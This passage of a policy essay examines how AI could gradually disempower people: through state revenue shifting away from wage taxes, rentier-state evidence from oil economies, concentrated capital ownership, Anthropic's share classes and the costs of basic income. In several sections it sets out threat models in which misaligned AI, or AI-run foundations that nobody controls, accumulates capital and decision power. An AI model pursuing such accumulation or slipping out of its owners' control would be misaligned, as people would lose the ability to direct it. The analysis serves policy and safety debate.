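Banking rules used to apply only to banks, so supervisors had little direct power over a cloud company that served hundreds of them. The EU changed this with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks must have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function, and European supervisors can inspect the most important suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers. The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

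Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties". The Treasury first named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under supervision in July 2026. In November it added five more, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, gave the reason in July, saying that when the same companies serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

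This kind of supervision should reduce outages and speed up recovery. It does not limit what suppliers charge, stop them from retiring a model, or prevent a foreign government from blocking access. It covers only services to financial firms, so a hospital or a warehouse benefits only if the supplier makes the same improvements for everyone.

Portability rules are meant to reduce the cost of leaving a supplier. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud customers can switch with at most two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 suppliers can no longer charge them for switching. Such rules could matter a great deal, because Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year. But fees are only part of the cost. A company can take its data and written instructions to a new AI supplier, but usually not a closed model it has paid to customise,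 and the instructions may produce different results in another model. If the insurer's switching costs fell from $120,000 to $60,000, its supplier could charge only about $5,000 a month more than a rival, rather than $10,000.

Publicly owned computers give researchers and small companies an alternative to the commercial clouds. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is enough to train useful models, but the largest commercial sites already had more than 100,000 chips that year. The EU has proposed several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. They would bring public capacity closer to commercial scale, although Europe would probably have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia.

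## Whether states would still serve people whose work they do not need

Bank supervision, portability rules and public computers protect people from powerful AI suppliers only if governments want to protect them. Some writers doubt that governments would still want to if AI did most of the work, because citizens would then have little to offer them.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published online in April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can affect who stays in power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxes earns more when its citizens earn more, so it pays for schools and roads, keeps the courts reliable and protects free speech. Educated citizens who can speak freely can then demand more from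 it.

According to Drago and Laine, if AI could replace nearly all workers, companies would stop hiring, revenue from taxes on wages would shrink, and governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Spending on education would no longer increase a government's income, so the government would have little reason to fund schools. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but without wages they could not pay for one.

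The name "intelligence curse" refers to the "resource curse", the pattern in which citizens of many countries rich in oil or minerals are poorer and less free than their country's wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. Competition could also discourage states from supporting their populations, because a country that taxed AI heavily to do so might fall behind its rivals.

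People who stop paying tax on wages can still vote, so in a democracy, the conclusion that the state would stop serving them follows only if their votes also lose influence.

### Taxes, soldiers and judges

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections alone keep a state responsive. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers needed men and money for war and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Charles I, for example, ruled England without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. AI could make states less dependent on people to pay taxes, serve in the security forces, and make and apply the law.

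Of the ways states depend on their people, taxes are the easiest to measure. The US federal government collected $4,485 billion in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the US Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Individual income taxes ($2,369 billion) and social insurance taxes, mostly on payrolls ($1,523 billion), made up 87% of that total. Their share was 84% in the whole of fiscal 2025, according to US Treasury figures. Corporation tax provided less than 7% of the 2026 total.

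The 87% overstates how much the government relies on people's work, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Taxes withheld from pay are a closer measure, and they made up about 69% of receipts in the first eight months of the year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). If that money disappeared, corporation tax would have to raise more than eleven times as much as it does now to replace it.

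Rapid automation might therefore first cause a budget crisis. The US government already borrows more than a quarter of what it spends, with a deficit of $1.99 trillion on outlays of $7.40 trillion (Burns (2026), in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*). Until it could tax AI profits on a huge scale, it would have a strong reason to keep people in work. The intelligence curse applies only once AI revenue has replaced taxes on wages.

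Soldiers and police officers restrain a government because they can refuse orders, and because they have families among the people they might have to shoot. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

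Judges, officials and juries also use their own judgement when they apply the law. Eighteenth-century English juries often valued stolen goods at 39 shillings, because stealing 40 shillings' worth from a house carried the death penalty. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the drafting and interpretation of laws, and even some judicial decisions. That would leave fewer people to soften a harsh rule, and the law could become too complex for citizens to use without an AI system to explain it.

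History gives less support to the idea that people lose rights whenever a government needs them less. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and its active-duty forces have shrunk from about 1.8% of the population in 1968 to about 0.4%. Americans did not lose votes or benefits as a result. But the government still depended on their taxes and work, so this example only shows what happened when it needed fewer of them as soldiers.

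A government that needs people's work may still treat them badly. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no rights. Workers gain influence when they can withhold their work and are hard to coerce or replace.

### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987), a book about the Arab world. Beblawi added that the money comes from foreigners and goes directly to the state, and that only a few people are involved in producing it.

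Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and examined whether its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its rating five years later. He controlled for income, religion, the country's earlier rating and OECD membership. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

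The effect was much larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if income per person was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

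Ross found less support for the specific claim that people demand a say because they pay taxes. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17%, and the influence of taxes faded within two or three years. Oil money could also hinder democracy by paying for soldiers or for patronage, which keeps supporters loyal.

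Comparisons between countries can mislead if oil states differ from others in ways the data do not capture. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Causation could also run the other way, since a dictator may drive out other industries and leave the country dependent on oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, pursued these objections with data going back to 1800. They followed countries over time, so that permanent differences between them could not distort the result, and found no evidence that resource wealth made countries less democratic. They concluded that of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected and at most eight had suffered.

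Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s and a strong one from about 1980, even when they compared each country with itself. As late as 1949 only four countries produced significant amounts of oil, and until the late 1960s a handful of international companies took most of the profit outside the West. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the largest producers. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries proved little without a comparison group. Many of the 53 had become more democratic, but countries without oil had become more so.

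Their explanation matters for AI because oil seems to have changed politics only once governments received the money. Private companies receive most AI income today, and governments get a share through taxes, much as the governments of oil-producing countries did before the 1970s. If that continued, AI companies might become independent of the public sooner than governments would.

The effect also depends on what kind of government a country has when the money arrives. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, measured windfalls by changes in the price of each country's main export, which few governments can influence. They found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies and almost none in deeply entrenched dictatorships, but made moderately entrenched dictatorships more repressive. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes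 Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and argued that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, a narrower claim than he made in 2001.

This evidence is much more worrying for people in dictatorships than for people in established democracies. But Caselli and Tesei's model suggests one reason democracies might be less safe with AI than with oil. In the model, politicians accept fair elections more readily if they can earn a good living after losing office. If AI made human work nearly worthless, politicians without much property would lose more by leaving office, and so would their staff.

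Dictators do not always neglect people they don't need. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

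Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s, so he had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early, defeat an uprising with drones, and withdraw its generosity once the threat had passed. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse.

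### Norway and Qatar

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. About 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, and its national fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But when it discovered oil, it had already been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden therefore warns that it is hard to judge how far countries in a different position could copy Norway.

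This is reassuring for rich democracies, since many of them have similar institutions today. Norway shows that such a country can receive a large income that owes little to its citizens' work and still spend it on them. But Norway still needs its citizens, because about 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than that income, employers compete for Norwegian workers, and the army conscripts both men and women. Its example therefore does not show what would happen if a country no longer needed its citizens.

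Qatar is closer to that situation. Gas and oil pay for most of the state, and foreigners hold more than 90% of the jobs. Qatari citizens receive free schooling and healthcare, and usually a government job if they want one, but they cannot vote out the ruling family. Their position resembles relative disempowerment. The country could not do without its foreign workers, but they have far fewer rights than citizens, partly because employers can replace them and the state can send them home.

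### People who already do not work

Democracies already support millions of people whose work they do not need. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired and disabled Americans, took 37% of federal spending in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, according to the US Treasury. Most of these people will never work again, so the government cannot expect to recover the money through taxes on their wages.

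Votes partly explain why states serve people whose work they do not need. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller compared US states that gave women the vote at different times. Local spending on public health rose by about a third soon afterwards, and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, although women had not suddenly become more valuable to the economy. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security turned older Americans into an unusually active group of voters, who then defended the program.

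Dictatorships also pay pensions. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries and found little difference in pension spending between democracies and nondemocracies with similar incomes and populations. Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889 under Otto von Bismarck, who wanted to draw workers away from socialism. His government feared workers partly because the economy needed them.

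Workers also have their own reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old, many have elderly parents, and they see a pension as something they have earned. People who have not earned one receive less. In 2026 the average retired worker gets about $2,070 a month from Social Security. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the US programme for old and disabled people with very little money, pays a single person at most $994 a month, which is below the poverty line. If AI prevented most people from ever having a career, their claim on the state would be more like an SSI recipient's than a pensioner's.

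People without work would have far more votes, however. If they were a majority, they could elect a government that taxed AI companies and raised benefits, and they would have strong reason to. Judging by the evidence from oil and pensions, an established democracy would probably support its people as long as elections decided who governed.

The greater danger is that elections would stop deciding whether the state serves these people. Today about 2.7 workers pay into Social Security for each person who receives it, and a government that cancelled an election would have to fear strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient officials. If most people lived on state payments, they could no longer make such threats, and the state could threaten to cut them off. The owners of AI companies would pay most of the taxes and could spend heavily to lower them. No democracy has been in this position. Pensioners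 live among workers and can rely on their support, so their experience is little evidence of whether democracy would last.

### Whether one loss would lead to others

People could lose influence over culture as well as over the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean the beliefs, customs, art and media that people pass on to each other. Until now, harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with those followers. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss content could keep such an ideology alive without human followers.

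Losses in the three systems could reinforce one another. For example, an AI company might grow rich by replacing workers and spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. People increasingly get their news and advice from AI systems, which may make them less suspicious of the company. The government, which by then relies on the company's taxes, might relax the rules, and the company could then replace more workers.

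Using one system to repair another can also leave people more vulnerable. If the government restricts AI-made media to protect culture, it gains power over what citizens hear about the government. Giving voters more control over the government gives others more reason to manipulate them.

Critics can reply that, by Kulveit and colleagues' own first premise, these systems serve people fairly well today. A healthy state and a free press should be able to correct a failing economy, especially at the start, when people still have wages, votes and relatives in the police. Voters do not need to understand gradual disempowerment to object to losing their jobs. Even the tobacco industry, which Kulveit and colleagues use as an example, eventually lost. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to roughly one in ten now.

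Kulveit and colleagues answer that the influence between systems does not inherently favour people, and that the same pressures would act on all the systems at once. Companies, ministries and readers would all turn to AI because it was cheaper or better, so there might be no unaffected system left to correct the others. The tobacco case also shows that correction can take decades, even against an industry that did not write the news or do the government's paperwork.

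The disagreement is partly about how strongly a loss of influence in one system causes losses in the others, which nobody has measured. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each point lost in one system costs them 0.2 points in each of the other two. Total losses across the three systems level off at about 17 points. If each point costs 0.4 points in each of the others, the total reaches 50, and at 0.5 or more it grows without limit. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that losses in one system can cause losses in another, but they cannot show from their examples that the effect is strong enough for losses to grow without limit.

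As long as the US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on pay, a fall in wages hurts both its budget and its voters, giving it two reasons to respond. If revenue from AI had already replaced those taxes by the time wages fell, only voters would be pressing it to act.

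## Whether owning capital would keep people in control

The most serious objection to the whole concern is that people whose work nobody needs could still own the machines that replaced them. Many retired people already live on shares or rent, and a shareholder can grow richer while her company dismisses its staff. If labour's share of income fell to 20%, most of the other 80% would go to the owners of capital, who today are people.

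### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, developed this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a response to Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that AI could invest their savings for them, and that if AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, they would have little to save, because companies can quickly make more copies and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of the compute they run on. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

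Davidson thinks this money would also give people influence over culture, because they would decide which AI-made films, news and advice to pay for. He also thinks political leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and that these leaders are few enough to agree on a response.

Davidson concludes that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI, which pursues goals its users do not share, or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. Those few might seize power or let markets leave everyone else with nothing to sell. He can imagine all of humanity losing control of aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

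This is little comfort to most people, because Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own enough capital to earn a significant income from it. He and Kulveit largely agree that most people would lose economic power, but they disagree about whether those owners would eventually lose it too.

They also use "aligned" differently. Kulveit replied that his argument does not need misaligned AI if "aligned" means that a system "does what the developer wants and approves". He has since given the example of a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, because people would be less reliable guardians. The AI systems keep the patents and reinvest the income. They do what the founder asked, but nobody receives the money or can redirect it, not even the founder if he later changes his mind. One such foundation would do little harm, but if many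 reinvested all their income while people spent part of theirs, the foundations would own a growing share of the world's capital.

### Property without wages

Kulveit argues that people who live on capital would depend more on the state, because shares are worth owning only while a state enforces the owner's rights. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now, since states already enforce all property rights. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered that wages limit the damage when property rights fail. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn more.

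The German inflation of 1923 wiped out savings accounts and government bonds. People of working age could earn new money once the currency was stable, but many who had lived on their savings had to ask for poor relief.

Duvenaud's answer is sound. He gives no reason to expect governments to confiscate shares, but a single confiscation, fraud or crash would permanently harm people who could never earn back their losses by working.

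Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the income. People would then have an income of their own that politicians would not have to renew every year. A later government could still change the law, so people's income would be more secure but not independent of the state.

### Income in somebody else's hands

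Kulveit also points out that an organisation can collect money in a person's name without giving that person any say. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king from around the 13th century. Medieval kings had a lot of influence over these taxes and could spend the proceeds. Charles III has practically no such power, although the officials still work in his name.

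Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose their power gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II defied it and lost his throne. American colonists won their independence by war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Britain's monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully only after these events. If AI followed this pattern, it would take some countries by force and the others would surrender, which is much closer to the familiar fear of an AI uprising than to gradual disempowerment.

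The objection is good, because Kulveit's example shows that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, but doesn't show that the power can be lost unnoticed.

OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but lost the dispute that followed. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The employees could pressure the board to reverse its decision because OpenAI needed their work. If AI had been doing that work, their threat to leave would have put much less pressure on the board.

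### How landowners lost their position

The landed aristocracy is a better example of gradual loss than the monarchy. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, notes that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, and in many countries this happened peacefully. Most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new kinds of capital. Many industrialists started with one factory or mine and reinvested the profits, so they needed little money from the landowners.

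Investing a little in every existing business would not have saved the landowners, because much of the growth came from businesses that did not exist yet. Small losses also add up. If 1% of all capital passes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners hold half after 69 rounds. At 10% per round, they hold less than half after seven.

But those newcomers were people. For humanity's share of capital to shrink, AI systems would have to own property or run organisations that nobody controls, like the philanthropist's foundation. Davidson doubts that competition pushes towards this, because an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits. Millidge himself sees little economic incentive to build fully independent AI, and thinks it is more likely to arise by mistake, through malice, or as people slowly give AI more autonomy.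 The history of the aristocracy is therefore better evidence that today's owners will lose some of their share to new owners than that people will stop owning capital.

### Owners who hand over decisions

Owners face the same competitive pressure as managers to let AI decide, so they could keep their profits and still lose control of what AI does with their capital. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks powerful people might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI takes over afterwards. Everyone who accepts puts pressure on the others, because those who refuse have less money and power in the meantime. Krueger also doubts that a small group of leaders could easily agree on restraint, since they would first have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

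Davidson answers that handing over decisions can be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that represented its owner well might give the owner more effective control. He also thinks people could respond to problems as they appeared, with help from AI systems that do research far faster than humans. This would fail if taking decisions back had already become too expensive, as it had for the invented insurer in year five.

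Davidson accepts part of Krueger's argument, that ordinary competition could push people to hand decisions to AI that is not aligned well enough, although he classes this as a problem of misaligned AI. Krueger expects well-aligned AI to perform worse or cost more, so companies might choose something less trustworthy even if they knew how to build AI they could trust. The two are close to agreement here, and the remaining question is mostly whether, in practice, owners would notice that their AI had stopped representing them. The cases of pilots, doctors and insurance reviewers who accepted a machine's answers suggest that many would not.

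### Who would own the machines

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine what would happen if human ownership survived. They argue that if machines could do all the work and governments did not redistribute wealth, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

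Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because saving by the rich raised wages and lowered returns while machines still needed workers. This effect would disappear in an economy that did not need workers. Labour's share of income would then tend to zero, as Restrepo also concludes.

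Small differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90% of its income from capital while the other reinvests half. At a return of 10% a year, the first family is 6.5 times as rich as the second after 50 years. At 30% a year, which full automation might make possible, it is more than 140 times as rich.

Scott Alexander describes a milder forecast in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If everyone had an equally good AI adviser, everyone would earn the same return, so the gap between rich and poor would stay the same instead of widening. Incomes would still be very unequal, because people's wealth differs much more than their pay. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution,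 and the highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for incomes could settle at about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return.

They doubt that returns would be equal, because some of the best investments are open only to large investors. Private companies, whose shares the public cannot buy, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Much of a young technology company's value lies in ideas that are hard for outsiders to assess and that the company does not want to reveal, so only large investors can afford to investigate.

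Ownership of listed companies is already extremely concentrated. The table uses Trammell and Patel's figures for American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of all publicly traded stock that US households own | Holding per household, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.02 times |

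In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. About half the wealth of the poorest half is in real estate, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because they are not used to make computers, robots or energy.

Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that economists who write about such a future change too little in their models. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he says that the human share of capital is more likely to fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel say their essay explores what follows from Piketty's model, which assumes property rights and markets. If Kulveit is right, ordinary people would be no better off than in Trammell and Patel's account, and the rich would be far worse off.

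### Two households

Imagine an economy with only two households. They earn the same wage, but one owns all the shares. Output doubles while the labour share falls from 55% to 20%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Wage of each household | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| Income from capital | $90,000 | $320,000 |
| **Household without shares** | **$55,000** | **$40,000** |
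| **Household with shares** | **$145,000** | **$360,000** |

The household without shares loses 27% of its income even though the economy's output doubles. Output would have had to grow 2.75-fold to keep its wage steady. The household with shares sees its wage fall by the same amount, but its total income rises by almost 150%, from 2.6 times the other household's income to nine times.

If the poorer household had owned 6.5% of the shares from the start, only 13% of what an average household owns in this economy, its income would not have fallen. If all American capital were as unequally distributed as listed shares and everyone earned the same wage, the 40% of households just below the richest tenth would end up about 4% better off, but the poorest half would lose nearly a quarter of their income.

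This would leave the middle group relatively disempowered. They could buy slightly more than before, but their share of all income would fall by almost half, so companies would have less reason to make what they wanted.

The government could restore the poorer household's lost $15,000 by taxing less than 5% of the income from capital. Trammell and Patel think that, as long as democracy lasted, redistribution would in some ways be easier than it is today because the economy would no longer rely on rewarding people for hard work. But the household would then get more than a quarter of its income from the state.

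Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep enough power to demand such payments because influence can come from the ability to cause damage as well as from useful work. Kulveit replies that a state that ran on machines would have less to fear from the weapons people might use, and would have a reason to see a large, free population as a threat. His reply is persuasive, and it leaves votes as the main protection for people who own little.

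### Shares in Anthropic

A household that owns shares receives income from the machines but may have no say in what they do. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 provides an example. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company has five classes of share and sells only Class A to the public. All the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

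A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders and gives them no right to profit. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, and can do so without losing this vote. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. Another share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to protect Anthropic's mission, elect a majority of the board. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders generally cannot change the result of any vote or election, "regardless of how they vote".

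The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

There is a case for this arrangement. Investors who wanted Anthropic to take more risks for profit could not force it to. Small shareholders also have little influence in any large company. Even if every share carried one vote, someone with $10,000 in a company worth $2 trillion would have one 200-millionth of the votes. Weak voting rights do not seem to reduce returns either. Lichtenberg cites calculations by the finance professor Jay Ritter that technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Such companies are also becoming more common, making up 41% of US stock-market listings in 2025, compared with about 10% over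 the previous 45 years.

Shares like these could therefore replace a lost wage, but not the influence people had because their work was needed. Employees can strike, or they can quit, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. A Class A shareholder who dislikes how Anthropic behaves can only sell the shares to someone else.

The listing does weaken another of Duvenaud's arguments. He had pointed out to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Davidson replied that such restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, rather than transfer it to AI. People can now buy shares in at least two of the three companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic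 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

At least for now, these listings also count against Trammell and Patel's expectation that the best investments will stay private. By Mowshowitz's estimate, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, and even the richest private investors would struggle to supply that much.

Small investors still received little of the gain. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), but it was selling only about 5% of the company, so they received at most about 1% of the company. Those who missed out on the offering price of $83 had to pay more once trading began. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq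 debut*). Private investors had valued it at $183 billion in September 2025.

More people will own a little of Anthropic through the index funds in their workplace pensions, as Revell (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. That will not help the many Americans who own no shares, unless a public wealth fund buys some on their behalf.

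## Proposals to replace income from work

Governments could buy shares for people who own none, send everyone cash, open investment accounts in people's names, or give people computing capacity to use or rent out. Each of these would need funding and would leave someone with the power to stop it later.

### Basic income and its cost

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. A government can start one quickly because it can fund the payments from taxes without first building up assets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested it in June 2026 as a response if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. According to Fortune (2026), he would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. No bill before Congress is that large. The Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Act, which Representative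 Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced in 2025, would pay 10,000 people for three years as a test, but it has not passed.

Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion. US corporations made about $4 trillion in profit before tax in 2025, so the payments would take about 81% of that, and more than 90% of what companies keep after existing taxes. Profits have risen since then, but even at $5 trillion, the payments would take 65% of profit before tax. A single person can already get about $12,000 a year from Supplemental Security Income, so the payment would only match an existing benefit.

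The net cost would be smaller, because many people would pay the money back in tax. Americans' personal income is roughly $27 trillion a year, so an extra 12% tax on all of it would raise the whole sum. Someone with an income of $100,000 would pay $12,000 and receive $12,000. But most of that income is wages, so if AI reduced wages, the tax would raise less just as people needed the payments more.

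The money would then have to come from capital. Suppose that output doubles and the labour share falls from 55% to 20%, as in the economy of two households described earlier:

| | Today | Output doubled, labour share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $32 trillion | $64 trillion |
| Income from capital | $14.4 trillion | $51.2 trillion |
| Share of it needed to pay each adult $12,000 | 23% | 6% |
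| Share of it needed to pay each adult $60,000 | 113% | 32% |

Income from capital here includes rent, interest and the money firms spend on replacing worn-out machines, so a government could not tax all of it. A typical full-time worker earns a little over $60,000. No tax on capital could pay everyone that much today, but in the richer economy it would take only about a third of capital income. The difficult period is early on, when some people have already lost wages to AI but it has not yet produced enough income to replace them.

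Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find the same problem in a model where a single company sells AI. At first the company's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces, so a tax on those profits cannot compensate the workers, and the government also has to tax people whose pay AI raises, such as machine learning engineers. Later the profits overtake the losses and a profit tax is enough. In the version with competing AI suppliers, the tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living rises and then falls, while the rate needed to give them an equal share of the growth keeps rising.

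### What happened when people received cash

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman founded, ran the largest recent American trial of monthly cash payments. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, a randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment added about 40% to the average household's income.

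In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their annual income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower, a difference equal to an eighth of the payments. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and there was no clear sign that they trained for new ones.

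Alaska provides evidence about payments that do not end after three years. Since the early 1980s, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. The 2023 dividend was $1,312 per person, including children (Fortune, 2024). In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had closely matched it before the dividend began. They found no effect on total employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that the money led some people to work less, but that residents also spent more in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff.

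For the same reason, this result should not be expected in an economy without jobs. If machines ran the shops and restaurants, extra spending would not create jobs for people. The Texas and Illinois trial has similar limits. Its participants lived among people with jobs, knew that the payments would stop, and had good reason to stay employable. A thousand recipients are too few to affect rents or prices. Donors funded the trial, so it required no new tax, and nobody campaigned to end it.

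The trials also mostly test whether cash makes people work less, which matters to governments because they need people to work. If governments no longer needed people to work, a fall of 1.3 hours a week would be harmless, and it would matter more whether people could live well for decades without a job. Swedish lottery winners provide a little evidence on that. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes made winners more satisfied with their lives, and that the effect lasted more than a decade. But the winners could choose how much to work, and most of them kept their jobs.

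### Public wealth funds

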